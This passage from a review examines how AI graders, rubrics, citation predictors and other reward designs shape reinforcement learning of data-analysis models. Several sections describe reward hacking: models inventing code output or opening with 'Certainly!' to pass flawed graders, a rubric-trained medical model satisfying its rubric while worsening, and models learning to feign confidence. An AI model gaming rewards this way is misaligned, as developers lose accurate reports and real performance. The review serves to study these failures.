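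A reward built on quality ratings can also lead a model to drop a minority view among experts. If 60% of experts preferred dollars and 40% preferred shares, a model trained only to maximise their approval would always choose dollars. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls such a loss of minority opinions "preference collapse".

### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

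Whether a preference survives training depends partly on who does the grading. Suppose individual human raters differ in how much they favour dollars over shares, with an average preference of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging across 100 raters typically leaves a preference of only 0.01, which gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 at a β of 0.02. A single model grader with a preference of 0.1 applies it to every analysis, which gives odds of 148 to 1 at the same β. Averaging would not remove a preference that all the human raters share.

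Developers can rarely afford human ratings for every training output, so they may train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. This can turn random noise in the ratings into a consistent bias. If the sampled raters liked logarithms slightly more than raters in general do, the reward model may learn that chance preference and apply it consistently. Ratings with almost no inter-rater reliability, like those in the ecology study, would give the reward model little to learn besides such chance preferences.

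Training can also respond to preferences that a many-analysts study is too small to detect. The red card study had 29 final analyses. Goel and colleagues had 6,872 machine-learning goals and generated eight plans for each goal they trained on, so one pass through the goals would produce about 55,000 scored plans. So the weak links between ratings and results in the human studies do not show that the same ratings would have little influence as a reward.

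Experiments with known right answers show how much the type of error matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short programming problems and reversed the test results for some groups of answers, chosen afresh each time. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. They also replaced the tests with model graders that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a larger grader and 0.704 with a smaller one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each grader was used in only one training run, and the two differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors.

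Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built repeated errors into the grading of arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and the model mostly opened with "Certainly!" and still did the sum. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and the model wrote code and invented the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the final accuracies as 64.3% for the "Certainly" version and 0.6% for the "python" version, compared with 85.6% under correct grading.

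A third version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly all the model's wrong answers were close enough to pass, so the scores no longer rewarded improvement. A grader that accepts plausible analyses could have a similar effect once the model has learned to make every analysis look plausible.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Alibaba's Qwen models. The evidence shows what can go wrong in training, but not how often a grader of data analyses would cause these problems.

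### How well models judge research

Several recent studies compare model graders with human experts on proposals, literature reviews and whole papers. They therefore give only indirect evidence of how well models judge an interpretation of a data set.

In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals written by nine AI systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. Scores from the three best model graders correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper treats as comparable to agreement between experts. But an average is easier to match than one person's scores. If a third expert's scores correlated at 0.56 with those of each of the first two, they would correlate at about 0.63 with the average. The models therefore agreed with the experts slightly less than such an expert would, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

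*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used 50 paid raters with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Two raters agreed 58% of the time, and the model grader matched an individual rater 68% of the time. The grader did well given how divided the raters were, since even a grader that always picked the more popular report would match at most about 70% of their verdicts. But there were only ten pairs of reports, and the interval around 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

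A model grader can agree with experts much less on some aspects of quality than on others. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a Qwen grader had a correlation of 0.55 with experts on whether a literature review covered the expected papers, but agreed with them less on whether the evidence supported the claims. Experts ranked human drafts first overall, while the grader gave them an Elo rating of 310, compared with 2,490 for drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Using these scores as a reward would push a model towards writing that sounds like a model's.

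*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar mismatch in 15 pairs of papers on matching topics. Model reviewers had scored the AI-written papers higher, but human judges chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. These pairs had the largest gaps in model scores, so they probably overstate the usual disagreement. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), two models gave all papers such similar scores that they could not separate accepted submissions from rejected ones. According to the paper, human reviewers also often raise different points, so matching them is an imperfect goal.

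Combining several model graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent graders:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so together they provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models with a correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than five. Neither paper tested models on grading research, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly warns that combining graders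 to produce a training reward reduces the biases of individual models but leaves the ones they share.

### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of specific criteria. Goel and colleagues used a language model to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each published paper. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan for reaching it. A frozen copy of the starting model then checked the plan against the criteria and seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. A plan that satisfied seven of the ten criteria received a reward of 0.7, minus any penalty for length or format.

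To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the model before and after training, with three experts for each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. This is good evidence that a reward based on quality ratings can produce work that experts prefer. However, nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether they would have led to better research.

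The experts also found the trained model's plans worse in some ways, preferring them in only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility. The grader had been rating the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger model not used in training rated them as less so. After about step 120, the grader's overall scores kept rising, but the stronger model's did not keep pace, and the plans began to include superfluous details. The researchers used the version from step 100.

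Even the stronger models' judgments of individual plans were noisy. When three of these models voted on whether plans met the criteria, their majority vote had a Cohen's kappa (another measure of inter-rater reliability) of 0.297 with the experts' consensus.

A rubric can also fail when the grader applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a strong grader. Frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same kinds of models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. These judges have their own biases, but the reversal suggests that the trained model had learned to satisfy the rubric while getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

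Taking criteria from a published paper causes a further problem for data analysis, because the paper's method is only one of several sound ways to analyze the data. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from a paper's goal and background and its criteria from the paper's method and experiments. As a result, the questions give away only 3.7% of the criteria, compared with 12% to 34% in earlier data sets, so a model can't earn the reward just by paraphrasing the question. But if the source paper measured volume in dollars, the rubric may include "measures volume in dollars", and an equally sound analysis of shares would lose a point. With ten criteria, that point is worth 0.1, the same gap as in the volume example.

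In Goel and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, plans also satisfied more of the criteria without the KL penalty (29.7%) than with it (23.3%), as judged by a stronger model. On inspection, they found no obvious exploitation of the grader. Dropping the penalty may be worthwhile for research plans, but when an analysis has two defensible answers, it removes the term that would have kept the model giving the lower-scoring one some of the time.

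### Rewards from citations and reviews

Other researchers have built rewards from how the scientific community received earlier papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

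Training also made the same model better at predicting peer review scores. On 611 pairs of submissions to a machine-learning conference, it picked the one with the higher score 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. Citations and review scores evidently share something that a model can learn. This may be importance, topic or style, but it is unlikely to be the soundness of the analysis, because the model reads little more than titles and abstracts, and an abstract usually states the conclusion without most of the choices behind it. If such a score were used as a reward for data analysis, it could favour conclusions that sound more likely to be cited.

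Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation predictor to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model wrote several ideas for each prompt, the predictor compared every pair, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models judged the results and preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained grader in place of the citation predictor, the figure was still 73%, so most of the improvement did not require citation data. Some of the improvement may come from preferences that the graders and the final judges share. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas in experiments.

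Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained an idea generator on predicted citations. To make their evaluation less circular, they compared its ideas with historical ones for the same research goal, taking into account how well cited the historical ideas were. They report that the generator's ideas had higher estimated impact after training than before. Estimated impact is still an estimate of how other researchers would receive an idea, and a popular idea can rest on a weak analysis.

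### When beating chance is enough

An imperfect grader can still teach a model to give better answers. Rad and colleagues measure a grader by *J*, the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A grader that accepts 70% of sound analyses and 50% of unsound ones has a *J* of 0.2. In their mathematical model, training with any *J* above zero eventually eliminates the bad answers, as long as the model being trained sometimes produces good ones at the start. A lower *J* above zero only slows this down. When they trained a small model to write Python code, accuracy rose with a positive *J* and fell with a negative one.

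In practice, slower learning can mean worse results, because training time is limited. In the same experiments, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 14.6 to 16.0 with a *J* of 0.3, depending on the type of error, compared with 20.8 with perfect grading.

The best argument for rewarding rated quality is that it could discourage errors that graders reliably recognise. The auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* rejected most analyses by agents told to seek confirmation, so a reward based on its verdicts would probably discourage that behaviour.

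But *J* compares sound analyses with unsound ones, so it gives no protection when both options are sound. It also averages across different flaws. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of sound analyses, 20% of those with an obvious coding error and 90% of those with many impressive but inappropriate covariates. If the two flaws are equally common, *J* is 0.25, but the analyses with inappropriate covariates receive more reward on average than the sound ones, so training would favour them.

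A grader's accuracy can also fall as the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The raters in the many-analysts studies judged teams' work, and those teams had not practised against their scores. Even the finance study's results, where ratings did predict narrower results, don't establish how well its evaluators would tell good analyses from bad ones after a model had trained for thousands of rounds to get high ratings from them.

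## Other ways to grade interpretation

A grader that scores whole analyses has to favor one even when two are equally defensible. A developer could instead score, for example, whether a model finds all the defensible choices, recovers a known effect, or predicts how much other analysts will disagree. Most existing systems of this kind only measure performance, so predicting how they would work as a training reward is partly guesswork.

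### List the choices before seeing the results

A multiverse analysis requires someone to judge which choices are defensible, but not which one is best. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes a multiverse system that Gao and Xiao built after their pilot with 150 agents. It starts from a published paper's data and code, and gives each job to a separate AI agent:

1. One agent reproduces the published estimate.
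2. Another lists the forks, such as which cases to include and how to measure the outcome. It found 138 to 266 options per paper.
3. A validity judge rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It checks whether the option estimates the quantity in the paper's claim, whether the statistics suit the research design and whether the option repeats another one. It also chooses the significance test.
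4. A programmer runs the combinations, usually 100 to 250 of them.
5. A reviewer checks the code against the list.

The validity judge finishes before the alternative estimates exist, so it can't reject an option for giving an awkward result. Across ten papers, the code review found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major problems. One agent, for example, had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test.

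The system ran 1,755 combinations across the ten papers, all from one management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Gao and Xiao count a combination as supporting the published conclusion if its estimate is statistically significant and has the same sign as the published estimate. By that standard, the share of combinations supporting the papers' main results ranged from 0% to 78%.

These percentages are most useful when they show which analysis choices a conclusion depends on. In Paper A (the papers are anonymous), all 216 combinations gave a positive effect, but only 30% were significant. The share was 58% with the published definition of the outcome and 2% with an alternative definition. Readers can see from this that the definition of the outcome is the choice to argue about, which they couldn't learn from a quality score of 7 out of 10.

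A high percentage can also mislead. In Paper J, 91 of 192 combinations supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened.

The main objection is that the validity judge is itself a grader. Gao and Xiao first used Anthropic models, then repeated the whole process with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two validity judges gave the same verdict on 66% of the 334 options that the researchers could match. Chance agreement would be about 40% if both judges used each of the three verdicts as often as the first judge did overall. The judges agreed more often on statistical technique (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%).

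These differences can change the result completely. The table leaves out Paper F, because the second run covered only its secondary finding.

| Paper | Support in the first run | Support in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 30% |
| C | 3% | 6% |
| D (first outcome in the first run) | 78% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| G | 17% | 6% |
| H | 0% | 38% |
| I | 10% | 46% |
| J | 47% | 0% |

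Gao and Xiao consider the overall verdicts the same for six of the ten papers, including Paper J, whose supporting combinations they had already discounted. For Papers A, D and H, they attribute the disagreement to the choice of significance test. When they used a third model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge those three papers, it did not approve any test for two of them.

An unlisted fork has no effect on the percentage. In Paper I, the treated and comparison groups were moving apart before the treatment. The first run adjusted for this trend in every combination. The second never listed the adjustment, so its figure was 46% instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling lists from several models. Even with pooled lists, the system fully crosses only the four to eight decisions the validity judge rates most important and mostly holds the rest fixed.

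The rules about estimands also affect the percentage, because the system keeps an option that changes the estimand but leaves it out of the calculation. Suppose a paper claims that trading grew, based on its value in dollars, but the number of shares traded shows a conflicting trend. If the judge treats the number of shares as a different estimand, the percentage won't reflect that conflict.

A developer should therefore not use the percentage as a reward. That would reward a model for reaching conclusions that one judge's list happens to support, and near-duplicate options could raise the percentage, since each combination counts once however similar it is to the others. Rewarding the model for finding the forks on a reference list, running them correctly and reporting every result would be safer. Analyses in dollars and in shares would then both earn credit, as long as both were on the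 list.

Gao and Xiao acknowledge that they cannot yet say how often their system raises false alarms. To find out, they would need cases with known strengths and weaknesses.

### Plant an effect in the data

Simulated data can provide such cases, because the researcher sets the answer in advance. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a data set from hidden equations that define how the variables influence each other. A language model then turns the variables into a story. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody has recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. Simply comparing irrigated and unirrigated fields would therefore mix the effect of irrigation with that of permeability.

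A program scores each answer against the hidden equations, so no grader has to judge how convincing the analysis looks. For some questions, the data are not enough to determine the effect, and the right answer is to abstain.

Leban and colleagues tested twelve models on two exams. On questions with a single right answer, including those where the model should abstain, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on the standard exam and 90% on the harder one. Every model did worst on intervals. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so less often, and in three-quarters of the misses the interval was centred on the true effect but too narrow. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. A reviewer could easily miss either fault in a polished report.

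Planted answers can also be used to reward a model during training. Chen, Chen and Lu (*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 causal questions with known answers. After a short warm-up on worked examples, the model scored 51.0% on an existing test. Training with GRPO raised its score to 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3, a much larger model from 2025. They used no KL penalty, but its absence matters less here than in the trading volume example because each question has only one right answer.

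However, the questions were closer to word problems than to data analysis. In one, the chance of a "high" appearance is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high, and the model has to pick the right calculation, which is to subtract one from the other. No question requires cleaning a file or deciding which cases to exclude. When another model reworded the test questions, the two best training methods still averaged 85.7%, so the skill did not depend on exact phrasing. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the skill carries over to real data sets.

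It may not carry over fully. The irrigation story states which variables affect which, while the red card analysts had to decide for themselves whether to include a player's club in their analysis. *InterveneBench* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier benchmark, which mostly tests calculation because it supplies the data in advance. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) also warns that synthetic data cannot replace real case studies, and recommends checking how an agent worked as well as what it found. In one of its tests, a model without specialised tools and instructions produced estimates that did not correlate with the planted effects.

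Researchers can narrow the gap by starting from real data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) takes real survey-style answers from language models, rebuilds them from group averages and random noise, and then shifts a few groups by a known amount. A method that flags an unshifted group has made a false discovery. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* shuffles the values of each variable in a real data set, which destroys any relationship between them. If an agent's answer stays the same after the shuffle, it wasn't based on the data. In a separate test, the researchers added an increasingly strong effect, and the agent's answers became more positive, as they should.

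A third option is to compare the model's work on real data with a reference analysis. According to Leban and colleagues, *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) does this for both the research design and the estimate. The reference is one analyst's answer, though, so an equally defensible alternative could lose marks.

### Reward accurate forecasts of disagreement

A model could also earn a reward for accurately estimating how uncertain its conclusion is. After analysing the data, it would forecast what independent analysts will find, and a program would compare the forecast with their results. Under a proper scoring rule, the model would get the highest expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates.

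In Gao and Xiao's pilot, 60% of agents found that trading volume had grown and 40% found that it had fallen. Suppose a model forecasts the chance that a randomly chosen agent found growth, and receives this reward:

reward = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for growth and 0 for decline.

| Forecast of growth | Reward if the agent found growth | Reward if it found a decline | Average reward |
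|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The accurate forecast scores highest, and the overconfident one loses 0.16 on average. A model can therefore use dollars in its own analysis and still score better by forecasting that many competent analysts would find a decline.

A similar rule works for dispersion. The model forecasts a range for the middle half of the estimates, and its penalty for each estimate is:

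penalty = width of the range + 4 × distance outside the range

Suppose five analysts estimate effects of −6, −3, −1, 1 and 4 percentage points. A forecast of −3 to 1, the true interquartile range, has an average penalty of 8.8. A forecast that is too narrow, −2 to 0, and one that is too wide, −6 to 4, both have an average penalty of 10.

GRPO can undo this because it rescales the scores within each group. Suppose half the forecasts in a group say 100% and half say 50%, and the program checks them all against one randomly chosen agent. If that agent found growth, the 100% forecasts get +1 and the others get −1. If it found a decline, the scores are swapped. Growth comes up 60% of the time, so the 100% forecasts average +0.2 and training reinforces them, even though their average reward was lower. Scoring every forecast against all the agents' results would prevent this, because the 50% forecasts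 would always score higher.

There is little direct evidence for this design. The human finance teams greatly underestimated how much their results varied from team to team, so a model has room to improve on them. Leban and colleagues score models' intervals against a planted effect, not against other analysts' results. The cost would be manageable with AI analysts, since a first report on all six market questions typically cost about $3 per agent in the pilot.

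The most serious objection is that if the other analysts all make the same mistake, the model is rewarded for predicting that mistake. The target also depends on who the analysts are. Nearly all the Codex agents counted shares, so a model scored against them would learn to forecast a decline with near certainty. Scoring a model against copies of itself would be worse, because it could improve its forecasts by making its own analyses more alike. The comparison group should include people or several unrelated models, and the model in training should have no influence on it.

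### Check conclusions against new data

Another approach is to have the analyst commit to a claim and a method, then test the claim on data that were held back or collected later. The reward depends on the result of that test.

New data can reduce sampling error, which extra analysts cannot do. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* gives an example in which each estimate has a standard error of 0.15 and analysts' choices add a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging 100 analyses of the same data set still leaves a standard error of about 0.15, because all the analyses share the same sampling error. Averaging 100 analyses of separate data sets of the same size would reduce it to about 0.02.

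Fresh data are also a good way to catch an analyst who searched for a significant result. If there is no real effect and the analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will be significant 64% of the time. A test that was significant the first time has only a 5% chance of being significant again in a new sample. A grader who reads only the final report could miss the search, because the chosen method may look sensible.

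Withheld data can become a less reliable test with repeated use, though. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* cites work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showing that repeatedly analysing the same data can lead to false findings even if each step looks sound. Rewarding a model for its score on withheld data would create the same problem, since each score reveals a little about that data. After thousands of rounds, the model could learn which conclusions pass without getting any better at analysis. Developers would need new data sets regularly, and collecting those can take months.

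The other weakness is that a biased result can repeat. If darker-skinned footballers got more red cards because they played in positions that involve more fouls, the withheld half of the records would show the same pattern, and an analyst who blamed the referees would pass the test. A good prediction can also come from a wrong account of cause and effect. *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data* (2025) found that programs that generate artificial data can predict well and still distort the causal effect. A new randomised experiment would be a much stronger test of a causal claim, but researchers cannot randomly assign skin colour.

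New data also would not settle a disagreement about which quantity to estimate. Dollar volume could keep growing while share volume keeps falling, and the new data would support both conclusions.

### Ask for several judgements

The last approach replaces a single score with specific questions about the evidence. The Subjective Evidence Evaluation Survey has 18 questions, which teams answer on a four-point scale or with "not applicable/I do not know". *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* explains that some questions ask how a team's belief in the hypothesis changed after its analysis, and others ask whether the study's methods were appropriate. Teams assess their own evidence and the data they received, whereas peer reviewers assess another team's work.

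The idea for a survey came from a many-analysts project on religion and well-being. Some teams had used methods that did not produce the standard effect size, and others doubted that the questionnaire meant the same thing to everyone who answered it. The organisers had no systematic way to report any of this. A survey would also have helped in the red card study, where Team 4 considered its own significant effect meaningless.

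The organisers consulted experts in three rounds to choose the questions, and 37 experts completed every round. The experts rated each item from 1 to 9 for inclusion. An item normally needed a median of at least 6 and an interquartile range of no more than 2. The organisers made one exception for an item with a median of 8 and an interquartile range of 4, because most experts strongly supported it and no other item covered its subject. This process shows that experts consider the questions worth asking, but not that the answers predict which analyses are sound.

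Teams say how plausible they find the hypothesis before they see the data, and complete the rest after submitting their conclusions but before seeing anyone else's. Organisers can then check whether teams tended to find what they had expected.

The survey is a flawed reward because the model will learn to sound confident if confident answers score well, or to express doubts about everything if doubts score well. Human teams have less reason to do this, because nobody rewards them for particular answers. The survey's developers also intend it to supplement effect sizes, not replace them.

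Some items could still become part of a reward if a program can check them. With planted data, the program could test whether a model was right to call the data inadequate. If the model forecasts how stable its result is, the program could score that forecast against other analysts' estimates. Answers that a program can't check are better used to inform readers than to train models.

### How each design treats the same report

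Suppose a model's write-up includes the 6.1% annual growth in trading volume but omits the fall in the number of shares traded. The multiverse and forecasting designs could penalise this omission, but the other designs would mostly fail to detect it.

| Design | What it can reward | What it cannot reward | Result for this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse analysis | Finding, running and reporting the listed choices | Finding a good choice that is missing from the list | Loses credit if the list includes share volume |
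| Planted effect | Correct estimates, well-calibrated intervals and abstaining when the data cannot give an answer | Choosing between defensible estimands | Full credit if the question specifies dollars; no single right answer if it does not |
| Forecast of disagreement | Knowing how much other analysts' results will vary | Spotting an error that all the analysts share | Loses credit if the model also forecasts that nearly everyone will find growth |
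| New data | Findings that hold up in another sample | Spotting a bias that the new sample shares | Full credit if dollar volume keeps growing |
| Structured survey | Only answers that a program can check | Sincerity about everything else | A chance to mention the other measure, but no penalty for leaving it out |
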